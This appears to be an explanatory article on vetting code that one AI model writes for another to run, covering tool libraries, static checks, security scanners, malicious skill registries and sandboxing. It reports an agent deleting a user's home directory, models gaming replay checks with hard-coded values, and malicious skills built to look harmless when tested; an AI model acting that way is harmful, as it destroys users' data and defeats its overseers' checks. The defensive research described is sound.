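# Checking tool code written by one AI model before another model runs it

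## Why one model runs code that another wrote

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer code as well as prose. An AI agent combines such a model with software that carries out the actions the model requests, like opening a file or running a command. Agents write a lot of code for their own use, because a ten-line script can sort a long list with far less computation than a model needs to work through the list in words. Many of these scripts are used only once, but developers now keep some of them so that a model facing a similar task can run the stored script instead of writing a new one. The model that runs the script is often cheaper than the one that wrote it, and often no person reads the code before it runs.

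A *tool* is a script or function that a model can call to do part of a task. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) adds that a tool has a name and stays available from one task to the next. The *author model* writes the tool, and the *calling model* later chooses it from a *tool library*, the store of approved tools, supplies its inputs and has it run. A tool's *specification* states what inputs it accepts, what it must return and what it may change, but the calling model may have little more than a name and a short description. The same model can fill both roles, but a later session still has no record of how an earlier one wrote the tool, or what it left untested, unless someone stored that information.

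The main reason to split the roles is to save money. Writing a program that handles a whole class of problems takes a strong model, but a much weaker one can fill in the inputs for a single problem. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare the costs in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. If a call to the strong model costs C and a call to the cheap one costs c, answering n requests with the strong model alone costs about nC. Having the strong model write a tool once, for the cheap model to use n times, costs about nc + C. When they wrote, GPT-4 cost over 15 times as much per call as GPT-3.5 Turbo. At exactly 15 times, a hundred requests would cost 1,500c with the strong model alone and 115c with the tool. Writing a tool actually takes several calls, so the saving starts a little later than the formula suggests.

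The price gap persists in 2026. *Skills* are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that a model loads for a kind of task. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), the freely downloadable model GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 with a relevant skill, at about $0.89 per test scenario, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8, also with a skill, scored 92.7 at $3.26. Weaker models may also benefit most from tools that models write. In tests on two websites in *The Tool Illusion* (2026), only the weakest model benefited from such tools in every setting.

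### The tool-maker pipeline

Cai's design appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) places it among the early libraries of stored code, beside Voyager, an agent that saved programs for playing Minecraft. Cai and colleagues chose six kinds of problem, including ordering five objects from clues, closing an unfinished string of brackets, and finding a time when two people can meet. GPT-4 was the main author model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the main calling model. The author model had to make a tool only once for each kind of problem, and it did so in three stages.

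In the proposing stage, the author model read three solved examples, called demonstrations, and wrote a general Python function to solve problems of that kind. If the function failed to run, the pipeline added the error message to the conversation and the model tried again, up to three times.

The verification stage used three more solved examples, the validation samples. For each, the author model wrote a short test that turned the question into inputs, called the function and compared the result with the known answer. When a test failed, the model was shown the error and again had up to three retries. It could correct the test, including the function call, but not the function itself.

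That rule suits the stage's main purpose, which was to produce worked examples of turning a question into a call, but it is a weak check on the function. A wrong algorithm stays wrong, and at best the tests keep failing until the retries run out and the pipeline discards the tool. In principle, a rewritten test can even hide a fault, for instance by adjusting the returned value before comparing it with the answer.

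In the wrapping stage, the author model combined the function and the worked calls into a text for the calling model. The prompt for this step opens with "Success! The function is correct." But the function had only passed three samples, so it could still have a high *failure rate*, the share of inputs in actual use on which the tool is wrong.

Cai and colleagues ran the tool-making stage five times on each task with GPT-4 writing the tools and five times with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 produced a tool that passed verification in 25 of its 30 trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 15 of 30. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed every trial on three of the tasks, mostly because its functions were too narrow and might work only on the examples it had seen. Verification stopped some bad tools, but the tool maker used error messages to correct its mistakes in only 2 of the 60 trials.

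The tools that GPT-4 made, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo then used, did well on 240 further problems of each kind:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tool | GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Closing brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% |
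| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9% | 100.0% | 55.6% |

On four of the six tasks, the cheap model with a tool beat the expensive model without one. But the 240 problems came from the same datasets as the six examples used to create each tool, and the researchers had the answers to all of them. A working system wouldn't have the answers to future requests, so it would decide whether to store the tool based on the three validation samples.

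### Stored code in 2026

Much stored code is now packaged in skills. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts. Its example is a PDF skill with a Python script that extracts a form's fields. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model runs such a script from the command line and receives only the output, not the code. Cai's calling model had the function's code in its context, whereas a model running a skill's script may see only a line such as "Validation passed".

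The files move easily between agents, but Griffiths (2026) points out in *Build once, run on any agent* that tools and permissions stay specific to the host. The same script may therefore have access to more on one machine than on another.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, found scripts in roughly 12,300 (14.6%) of the 84,200 skills they collected from GitHub. Only 35.2% of the skills included steps for verifying results. People wrote many of these skills, but Anthropic advises users to ask the model to capture its successful approaches as code in a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. Nous Research already markets *Hermes Agent* as an agent that creates skills from experience and improves them during use.

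Research systems automate more of the cycle. In *ToolLibGen* (2025), GPT-5 writes functions and merges related ones into a library. A Python interpreter checks the syntax, and a reviewing agent has GPT-4.1 try the merged code on the questions the functions came from. Models that later use the library are prompted not to trust the retrieved tools too much. In *GATE* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o build, review, merge and prune a library for smaller models to use, and admitted only tools that had been used in a correct solution. That filter needs known answers, but the agents in *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* build their library without them.

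*How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a close successor to the tool-maker pipeline. The researchers recorded a model completing a task once, then had the same model turn the mechanical steps into programs. When three open-weight models reused programs written by Opus 4.8, they needed 72 to 81% fewer tokens (the units of text that providers bill for), and their average scores rose by 16 to 25 percentage points.

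Before admitting a program, the system checks that its inputs and outputs fit together, runs a syntax or build check, and replays the original task in a fresh *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. If a program fails, the system returns it to the model that wrote it, which repairs the program itself. This improves on repairing only the test calls. The replay uses only the values from the original request, so a program can pass with one of those values hard-coded. Three sets of programs from the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 had this fault and gave wrong answers when the request changed.

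### What trusting a tool involves

Suppose a model wrote the following function for a single job, and the function is now in a library where other models can find it.

```python
import os
import zipfile

def unpack_archive(archive_path, folder):
    """Unpack a zip archive into folder. Return the number of files."""
    count = 0
    with zipfile.ZipFile(archive_path) as archive:
        for name in archive.namelist():
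            if name.endswith("/"):
                continue
            target = os.path.join(folder, name)
            os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(target), exist_ok=True)
            with open(target, "wb") as out:
                out.write(archive.read(name))
            count += 1
    return count
```

The function goes through the names stored in the archive and skips folder names. It joins each remaining name to the destination folder's path, creates any missing subfolders, writes the contents to that location and adds one to the count. According to its description, the function puts files in the folder and returns a number. A sensible specification would also forbid changes outside the folder. A calling model that needed to open a customer's attachment would supply the two inputs, have the function run and get back a number such as 12.

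To say that the calling model can trust this function is to make several separate claims:

- The code is well formed, meaning that Python can read the text as a program.
- It runs. Given an ordinary archive and a folder it may write to, it finishes without crashing.
- Its results are right on the inputs that will occur. The number matches the files on disk and their contents are intact, for the archives that people really send and not just the one at hand when the author model wrote the function.
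- It changes only what it should. Here the changes are the whole point of the call, yet the returned number carries no information about where the files went.
- The calling model will use it properly, which means passing the right archive, choosing a folder where nothing valuable can disappear under a file of the same name, and reading the number for what it is.

A program that runs must be well formed, but beyond that, one claim about it can easily be true while another is false. A correct count is no evidence that the files are in the right place, and testing the function alone cannot show what a different model will pass to it.

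A crash produces an error message that the calling model can act on, whereas a *silent error* is a wrong result that arrives with no crash, warning or message. Ni and colleagues saw both when they had a model write programs from a skill's instructions without first watching the task run. Programs failed visibly on 32 of the 84 tasks, and the model recovered by falling back on the skill. On 10 other tasks, a program returned a wrong answer without an error, and 9 of those tasks scored zero.

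Whether a tool is correct depends on the inputs its callers give it. Cai's meeting function, which scored 100%, goes through each person's free slots in the order they arrive and returns the first overlap that is long enough. When the slots are in time order, as in the published example, that overlap is the earliest. If a calendar program supplies them in some other order, the same function can return a later time than it should, again with no error.

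### Mistakes, misuse and malice

The author model can cause harm by mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo's overly narrow functions are one example, and the programs with values from an old request written into them are another. Nobody designed these faults to escape notice, so a test with the right input will expose them, but it is hard to think of that input.

A model can misuse a tool even when the tool's code has no fault. Cai and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 scored 87.5% when calling the bracket function it had written, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, scored 92.2% with the same function. The function takes an unfinished string and returns the missing closing brackets. GPT-4 did worse because it sometimes added a few closing brackets before passing the string on, so the function completed the altered string instead of the original. Similarly, a calling model could point the archive function at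 a folder of a user's documents and overwrite one of them.

Some code is deliberately malicious, and an attacker can write it to behave well whenever someone is likely to be testing it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers built a skill that they presented as a GIF maker but that could secretly download and run ransomware. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages from a single campaign on ClawHub, a public registry of skills.

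It is still hard to say how common malicious skills are overall. Liu and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%, and patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent in 5.2%. The odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for skills with only instructions. Their scanner could not reliably separate malware from careless coding, so the 26.1% includes both attacks and honest mistakes, and the 5.2% is an estimate based on suspicious patterns rather than a count of proven attacks.

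An attacker can also exploit an honest mistake. The archive function contains nothing hostile, but it accepts any names in the archive, and whoever prepares the archive chooses those names.

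## Checking the script without running it

*Static analysis* is any automatic inspection of code that does not run it. It is the natural first step because it is quick and the code can't damage anything until it runs. It also covers lines that a trial run may never reach, such as the branch that handles an empty file. The fastest inspections take milliseconds. The most expensive is having another model read the code, which costs as much as any other request to that model.

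A checker for a tool library can easily run code by accident. When Python imports a file, it executes every line outside a function, and installing a package can execute code that came with it. The checker therefore has to read files as text and look up packages without installing them.

### Parsing

A *syntax check* tests whether a text is a well-formed program in its language. A parser splits the text into words and symbols and arranges them in a tree according to the language's grammar. Python comes with one, in its `ast` module. It rejects this function, because the first line lacks a colon at the end:

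```python
def mean_delay(delays)
    return sum(delays) / len(delays)
```

It accepts this one, which has the colon but a different fault:

```python
def mean_delay(delays):
    return sum(delays) / len(delay)
```

The tree for this function contains a return statement, which contains a division with a call on each side. The argument to `len` is the name `delay`. The grammar requires a value there and accepts any name, whether or not it is defined.

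Parsing checks only whether a script follows the language's grammar, not whether it does what was intended. In the archive function, `count -= 1` would parse just as well as `count += 1`. The result also applies only to the version of Python used for the check. Python 3.12 accepts some ways of nesting quotation marks that Python 3.11 rejects, so the check should use the version installed where the calling model will run the tool.

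Models rarely write Python that fails a syntax check. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) categorized the 25,705 errors from failed tests of Python classes written by seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. None were syntax errors. The most common, at 43.8%, was AttributeError, which Python raises when code tries to use an attribute or method that an object doesn't have. TypeError, raised when an operation is applied to the wrong kind of value, made up 21.7%.

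Syntax errors also account for a small share of compile failures in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with type checks. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), perfect syntax would have fixed only 9.0% of the programs that failed to compile on one set of problems and 4.8% on another. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that about 6% of such failures are purely syntactic.

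Models seem to have more trouble when they change large existing projects. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), a category that included missing braces and misplaced statements made up 25.2% and 23.1% of the issues in two models' code. The third model had only 1%, but it often returned empty or partial code, which left little to check for faults. The category also included some type errors, so the share for syntax errors alone must be lower.

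### Names and imports

The next check is whether every name the code uses is defined. A linter, a program that searches source code for likely mistakes, rejects the version of `mean_delay` that contains `len(delay)`, because `delay` is never defined. Python would raise an error only when that line ran, so if the line were in a rarely used branch, the tool could work for months before failing.

A missing import is a common fault of this kind. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied contest-style programs that seven models wrote in C, C++, Java and Rust. Missing imports accounted for 56.6% of the compilation errors in C++ and 35.5% in C. Most of the models were small or old. The newest, gpt-oss:120b, made this mistake only once in C++, while Gemini 2.0 Flash made it 532 times.

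Fixing the reported error often left others in the program. Nogueira and colleagues gave most of the models the error message and let them try again. Even for the kinds of error that were easiest to fix, such as a missing import, only about 12 to 15% of the programs then passed all their tests.

Imports raise a further question, because the name may refer to something outside the file. A checker that compares imports with the installed code rejects this line, since Python's `zipfile` module has no such function:

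```python
from zipfile import unpack_all
```

If a package isn't installed, the checker can look it up in a public registry to see whether it exists. The main ones are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it, which is known as slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 invented package names. Each model answered about 40,000 programming questions, and Churilov looked up the package names in the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were for packages that did not exist when the model wrote the name, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, with invented names in 3.9% to 5.9%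 of Python answers.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several providers. Few people seem to have tried. About six months later, 25 of 2,282 invented names had appeared in a registry, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages the registries had removed.

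A name that does not exist causes an obvious failure at installation. The more dangerous case is a name that exists but belongs to the wrong package, and an existence check passes it:

```text
pip install tabula
```

A script that reads tables from PDF files may correctly contain `import tabula`, but that module comes in a package called `tabula-py`, and the command above installs a different package. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models that run on a local computer. Half of the invented package names they flagged were already registered on PyPI, including `tabula`. They caught these with a classifier trained on features of the name and its registry entry.

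The mismatch between module and package names also causes false alarms. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted 26 names as packages that all five models had invented, when they were correct import names for real packages. A tool library can avoid much of this guesswork by accepting only packages from a fixed list, with exact versions.

### Types

A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. Python lets an author annotate a function with the types of its inputs and result, and a type checker such as mypy or Pyright compares each operation with those annotations. In this version of the function every name exists, including `count`, which belongs to all Python lists:

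```python
def mean_delay(delays: list[float]) -> float:
    return sum(delays) / delays.count()
```

A type checker rejects it, because `count` reports how often a particular value occurs in the list and so needs that value as an input. The same checker accepts this version:

```python
def mean_delay(delays: list[float]) -> float:
    return sum(delays) / (len(delays) - 1)
```

Given delays of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, it returns 30 instead of 20, although every operation receives the kind of value it needs and the result is a number, as the annotation specifies.

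The check does little without type annotations. By default, mypy skips the body of a function that has none, so it would find no type errors in `unpack_archive`, whatever that function did. A library can require annotations and turn on mypy's stricter settings.

Type checks are worthwhile because AttributeError and TypeError together made up 65% of the errors in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*. A checker can't predict all of these errors because it often lacks information about objects that come from elsewhere. The TypeScript experiment gives a more direct comparison. When researchers stopped models from continuing a program in any way that would break the type rules, compilation failures fell by 74.8% on the first set of problems and 56.0% on the second. The experiment used older open-weight models.

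However, enforcing types while a model writes code can make the program worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* repeated the comparison and found that models produced significantly more correct programs when they wrote freely and a type checker inspected the finished code. For a tool library, that favours letting the author model finish writing before checking types.

### What no checker can decide

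No checker can catch every fault and also accept all sound code. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s about questions that depend on what a program computes, not on how its text looks. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no automatic procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for "Does this function ever return a negative number?" To find out whether some program P finishes, they could write a function that runs P, throws away the result and then returns −1. That function returns a negative number exactly when P finishes. The checker would therefore solve Turing's problem, so it can't exist. The same construction works for "Does this function ever return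 a wrong count?" and for most other questions one would want to ask about a tool.

Rice's theorem allows many useful checks. It concerns a single method that must work on all programs, so a formal proof can still settle a question about a particular program. Limited questions can also be answered, such as whether a function finishes within a million steps on a given input.

The practical consequence is that a checker which always gives an answer will sometimes give the wrong one. If it rejects code that it can't settle, it raises false alarms, and if it accepts such code, it misses faults. Type checkers mostly err towards false alarms:

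```python
def column_width(n: int) -> int:
    return 5 if n * n >= 0 else "five"
```

The square of a whole number is never negative, so this function always returns 5. A type checker still reports the text "five" as an error, because it checks both branches without working out that one never runs. This false alarm does little harm, since the author can delete the useless branch. Both kinds of error do more harm in security scanning.

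### Security scanners

A security scanner looks for code that an attacker could exploit. Bandit, a scanner for Python, builds the syntax tree and applies a rule to each kind of risky operation. Semgrep matches patterns that resemble the source code. CodeQL stores the program in a database, so a rule can follow a value from where it enters the program to where it could do harm.

Bandit flags this way of opening an archive:

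```python
import subprocess

def unpack_archive(archive_path, folder):
    command = f"unzip {archive_path} -d {folder}"
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

`shell=True` passes the text to the system's command interpreter, which treats a semicolon as a separator between commands. Someone who controls the archive's file name could therefore add a command of their own.

The original `unpack_archive`, which reads the archive with `zipfile`, contains none of the operations on Bandit's list. It opens and writes files, as many harmless scripts do. Its fault is that it accepts any name in the archive, so a file whose name begins with `../` is written outside the destination folder. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports tests in which GPT-4o wrote code with this weakness, but a safeguard in Python 3.12 blocked the attack. `unpack_archive` doesn't get this protection because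 it writes each file itself instead of calling Python's own extraction function.

An alert is only a reason to look more closely. *SecDrift* (2026), which ran Bandit and Semgrep on generated code, warns that an alert does not establish that anyone could exploit the program. A second scanner may also add little. In that study, Bandit flagged 515 programs, including all 363 that Semgrep flagged.

The share of real weaknesses that scanners catch depends heavily on the kind of weakness. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that people who examined generated programs judged 39% of them vulnerable. Semgrep caught 54% of the vulnerable programs and CodeQL 34%. Only 52% of the programs Semgrep flagged and 67% of those CodeQL flagged were actually vulnerable.

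*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) reports far lower detection rates on SecEvalPlus, a benchmark that tests whether programs withstand attack. Semgrep and Bandit flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. Many of the weaknesses it tests for, such as a missing permission check, have no pattern in the code that a rule could match.

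Blain and Noiseux report the worst result. They used a mathematical solver to confirm 90 flaws by finding inputs that would trigger them, and six common scanners missed 88 of these. A typical flaw was the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which is meant to reserve memory for n four-byte numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, an n of 2³⁰ + 1 makes the product wrap around to 4, so the program reserves room for one number and then writes more than a billion.

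Readers have reason to discount that figure, because Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the competing analyser. The solver also assumed 32-bit arithmetic, whereas this multiplication uses 64 bits on most current computers. The result is a fair warning about low-level C code but a poor estimate of what scanners miss in a library of Python scripts, because Python's whole numbers don't wrap around.

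False alarms can do damage when a model acts on them. Lunghi and colleagues passed alerts to models that were writing web servers. The task required each server to accept connections from other machines, which a Semgrep rule forbids. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting and made the server unreachable, although the prompt told them to put the task first.

The researchers also found that scanner results overstate the security of code written with the scanner's help. On a benchmark chosen to suit the scanners, feeding alerts back to the model significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. A separate security judge, which the researchers had validated against human labels, confirmed a significant improvement in only 2 of them. If the author model has already seen a scanner's alerts, a clean report from the same scanner is weak evidence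 that the code is secure.

### Vulnerable and malicious skills

The largest body of measurements covers public skills, many of which are written by strangers to the people who install them. For their January 2026 study, Liu and colleagues started with 42,447 skills collected in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, those not in English and those whose source had disappeared. A rule-based scanner and a set of text classifiers picked out 12,847 candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each one.

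This procedure produced the overall figure of 26.1%. Of all skills, 13.3% showed signs that they could send private data elsewhere, and 11.8% showed signs that they could gain more access than they should. The definition of a vulnerability was broad and included milder faults, such as not specifying the exact version of a package. To test the procedure, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found 63 vulnerable. The automatic procedure caught 52 of those and raised 8 false alarms, 4 of them on legitimate security tools.

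Skills with scripts had 2.12 times the odds of a vulnerability, where odds are the number of vulnerable skills in a group divided by the number of sound ones. If that figure isn't adjusted for other differences between the groups, roughly 40% of skills with scripts and 24% of the others were vulnerable, which makes skills with scripts about 1.7 times as likely to have a vulnerability, not 2.12 times.

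The 5.2% of skills that looked deliberately malicious is a poor guide to how many really were. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, used rules and a model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380, then ran each one in an isolated container with decoy passwords and keys. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. One posed as a calculator while its script gave an attacker control of the user's machine.

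That is 0.16% of the collection, about a thirtieth of the earlier estimate. The true figure is probably higher, since the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and a short trial can miss harmful behaviour. But alerts from static checks alone were very poor evidence of malice, since at most 1.1% of them pointed to a skill that the researchers later confirmed as malicious.

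Newer detectors combine rules with a model that considers what the skill is for. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, use fixed rules to collect suspicious passages, and then a small model, Gemma 4, judges whether the skill's stated purpose explains them. Reading a password file might make sense in a backup tool, for example, but not in a calculator. They compared several detectors on the 157 confirmed malicious skills and 299 harmless ones:

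| Detector | Malicious skills missed | False alarms on harmless skills |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 92.8% | 4.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, rules only | 84.1% | 13.7% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, with a model | 79.1% | 20.7% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 12.7% | 16.7% |
| SkillLite | 26.3% | 4.8% |

The rules alone missed most of the malicious skills, and the detectors that missed the fewest raised many false alarms. All the versions that included a model used a small one, so a stronger model might do better.

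Even SkillLite's 4.8% false alarm rate is high when malicious skills are rare. In a registry of 100,000 skills with 160 malicious ones, SkillLite would catch about 118 and raise nearly 4,800 false alarms, so only about one alert in 40 would be correct. This matters less for a library that adds a few tools a week, because someone can investigate every alert.

An author who wants to hide harmful behaviour can write code that looks harmless to both rule-based scanners and reviewers. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a stranger's tool than for one written by an honest model.

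### Reading by another model

A model can read the whole script and compare it with its description. It may notice, for instance, that `unpack_archive` never checks the names in the archive, even though no single line looks dangerous. Blain and Noiseux asked models to review the security of 89 programs that the same models had written, all with confirmed flaws. The models identified 70 as vulnerable, with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. Because every program was flawed, the test didn't measure how often the models would flag sound code.

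A model finds far fewer problems when it isn't looking for them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, planted malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples. They gave each sample to an agent as text, asked it to package the project as a tool, and counted how often it refused because of the danger. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused only one of the 371 samples (0.27%). The best of the six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28%.

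The researchers then told two of the models to assess the project's safety first and to refuse if they found it unsafe. Refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each model still packaged more than 110 of the 371 malicious samples. Both models are now old, and a stronger model from late 2026 may do much better.

Ou and colleagues' 2026 results, from a different test and mostly on small models, also suggest that a reader needs a clear assignment. When small models read whole skills without help, their alerts were mostly right, but they often missed malicious skills. With SkillLite, the combined score for catching malicious skills and avoiding false alarms was higher for all five models on all three test sets.

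Much of SkillLite's benefit came from working out what each skill was supposed to do. On one set of test skills, it missed 3.9% of the malicious ones with this step and 70.8% without it. A library should therefore give the reviewing model the tool's specification along with the code, and ask whether each thing the code does is necessary for the tool's purpose.

Reading a tool's code can miss problems in how an agent later uses it. Shao and colleagues also had eight models carry out pairs of similar tasks, in which an agent could make a tool for an innocent job and reuse it where security mattered. In one pair, the agent had to unpack an ordinary archive, then one that might contain a path leading outside the folder. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, according to a model that acted as judge. Depending on the model, the tool was vulnerable in 24 to 48% of cases. In another 20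 to 40%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the situation required.

Some faults in a tool also depend on facts that are not in the file:

```python
def count_late(delays: list[float]) -> int:
    """Count the deliveries that were more than a day late."""
    return sum(1 for delay in delays if delay > 24)
```

The code parses, every name exists, the types fit and a scanner finds nothing to flag. The function is right if the delays are in hours, but if they are in minutes, it counts a delivery half an hour late as more than a day late. A careful reader can point out that the description gives no unit, but can't tell from the code which unit the data will be in.

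## Running the script in a sandbox or simulator

Running a tool can answer questions that reading its code does not. Anyone who runs `count_late` on last week's deliveries and sees nearly all of them counted as more than a day late will suspect that the delays are recorded in minutes. But running unfamiliar code for the first time can also delete files or send private data to a stranger. *Virtual execution* moves that trial run to a sandbox or simulator, away from the real system.

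### Two kinds of run and a prediction

A sandbox runs the code. If `unpack_archive` passes, it opened a particular archive and finished without an error, within the time limit and with the versions of Python and its packages installed there. Its output could still be wrong.

Many tools need something that an empty sandbox lacks, such as a payment service or a robot arm. The real code can run against a simulator, a program that imitates the service or device. A pass shows that the code works with the simulator, but it is evidence about the real system only to the extent that the simulator behaves like that system.

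A model can also read the code and an input, then predict what would happen without running the code. People sometimes count this as virtual execution too. A pass means only that the model expects the code to work, so its reliability depends on how accurate the model has been on similar predictions.

### How isolation works

Programs use system calls, which are requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system), for almost everything outside their own memory, such as opening files, using the network and starting other programs. Sandboxes differ in which system calls they allow and in which component handles them.

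The simplest measure is to run the tool as a separate process with limits on time and memory, so that an endless loop or a list that keeps growing can't bring down the machine. However, the process can still read or delete any file that its user can. Linux has further controls that restrict a process's access to files and the network. *Sandlock* (2026) builds a sandbox from these controls and aims to start it in under 10 milliseconds, because setting up a container is a lot of overhead for a Python call that may last only 50 milliseconds.

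A container uses Linux features called namespaces to hide the machine's other files, processes and network connections from the script, and control groups to cap the script's memory and processor time. The script can't open a customer database unless someone has put it in the container. However, all the containers on a machine share its kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for code to escape.

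gVisor reduces this risk by intercepting the system calls. It is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the tool's requests itself, so the tool has much less contact with the real kernel. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly this way, and some build tools have trouble running at all.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, isolates the tool further by giving it its own kernel. Kata Containers and Firecracker work this way. Code that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine and would need to exploit another flaw to reach the host computer. MicroVMs take longer to start than a plain process, so some services keep a few running in advance.

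WebAssembly is a compact set of instructions for a simple virtual machine. A program in this form can access only its own block of memory, and it can't use files or the network unless the surrounding software allows it. The system that *wasm agent* describes requires a model to name each directory its code may use, and logs the request. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for AI agents in finance, requires WebAssembly for all code that agents write. The software that enforces the isolation can have bugs, so the paper overstates its security by calling it mathematically secure. Python scripts need an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, and some packages don't work there.

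A restricted container will confine the damage from most honest mistakes. Code from strangers justifies gVisor or a microVM, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends one of these for any agent that runs generated code. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, from anecdotal evidence, that most users of AI coding agents don't run a sandbox.

### A default setup

These commands copy some sample data and run a tool on the copy in a Docker container:

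```bash
cp -r sample_data /tmp/trial
docker run --rm --network none --read-only \
  --cap-drop ALL --user 1000:1000 \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 64 \
  --volume /tmp/trial:/work --workdir /work \
  tool-checker timeout --signal=KILL 30 python run_tool.py
```

`--network none` cuts off network access, so the tool can't send data out or download unchecked code. NVIDIA advises against letting sandboxed code open any connection without a person's approval. If a tool needs a particular service, the sandbox can allow only that service's address.

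The container holds no passwords or access keys, so a tool running in it has none to leak or misuse. Docker doesn't copy any in from the user's session by default. NVIDIA lists the folder where people keep keys to other computers as a major target for theft, along with source code.

The tool works on copied data because it may delete or overwrite the wrong thing. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, a user asked Anthropic's Claude Code to clean up an old project in December 2025, and the agent ran a delete command that listed three project folders and then the user's entire home directory. Docker has a reason to publicize such cases because it sells sandboxes, but they are still a good reason to use copies.

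The tool has a 30-second time limit because static analysis can't always determine whether the tool will finish. If the tool reaches the limit, the checker should record a failure, or allow more time if the job is known to be slow.

The other options make the container's own files read-only, remove administrator powers, and limit memory and the number of processes. `--rm` deletes the container afterwards. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a shared sandbox can carry data or altered files from one user to the next.

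A strict sandbox also causes some working tools to fail. For example, a currency converter that looks up today's rates will crash without a network. The checker can give it a simulated rate service instead of opening the network to every tool.

### Ten steps of a molecular simulation

In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) measured how many faulty scripts get past each stage of checking. The scripts were for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the movement of atoms. Each script describes a material, the forces between its atoms and the conditions of the experiment. A full simulation can take a lot of computation, so it helps to find mistakes early.

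The researchers gave three tasks to eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and collected ten scripts per model for each task, 240 in all. The easiest task was to bring a block of aluminium to room temperature and pressure. The next was to melt nickel by heating it from 300 to 2,500 kelvin. The hardest was to fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 kilometres per second.

Software put each script into a standard form, parsed it, and shortened the simulation to 10 steps. A run that short takes little computation and still exposes many faults, such as commands in the wrong order. For scripts that ran, a checklist covered the physical setup, including the system's size, temperature, time step and heating rate. Experts applied the checklist by hand for the five older models. For the three models from 2026, the researchers used an automatic version, and no expert has confirmed those results.

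| Task | Scripts | Parsed | Ran 10 steps as written | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at room temperature | 80 | 76 | 61 | 58 |
| Melting nickel | 80 | 69 | 26 | 23 |
| Niobium impact | 80 | 48 | 11 | 1 |

Another 39 scripts ran only after the software replaced their description of the forces between atoms with a dummy that has no forces. This showed that the description had stopped them from running, and in 23 of them it was the only fault.

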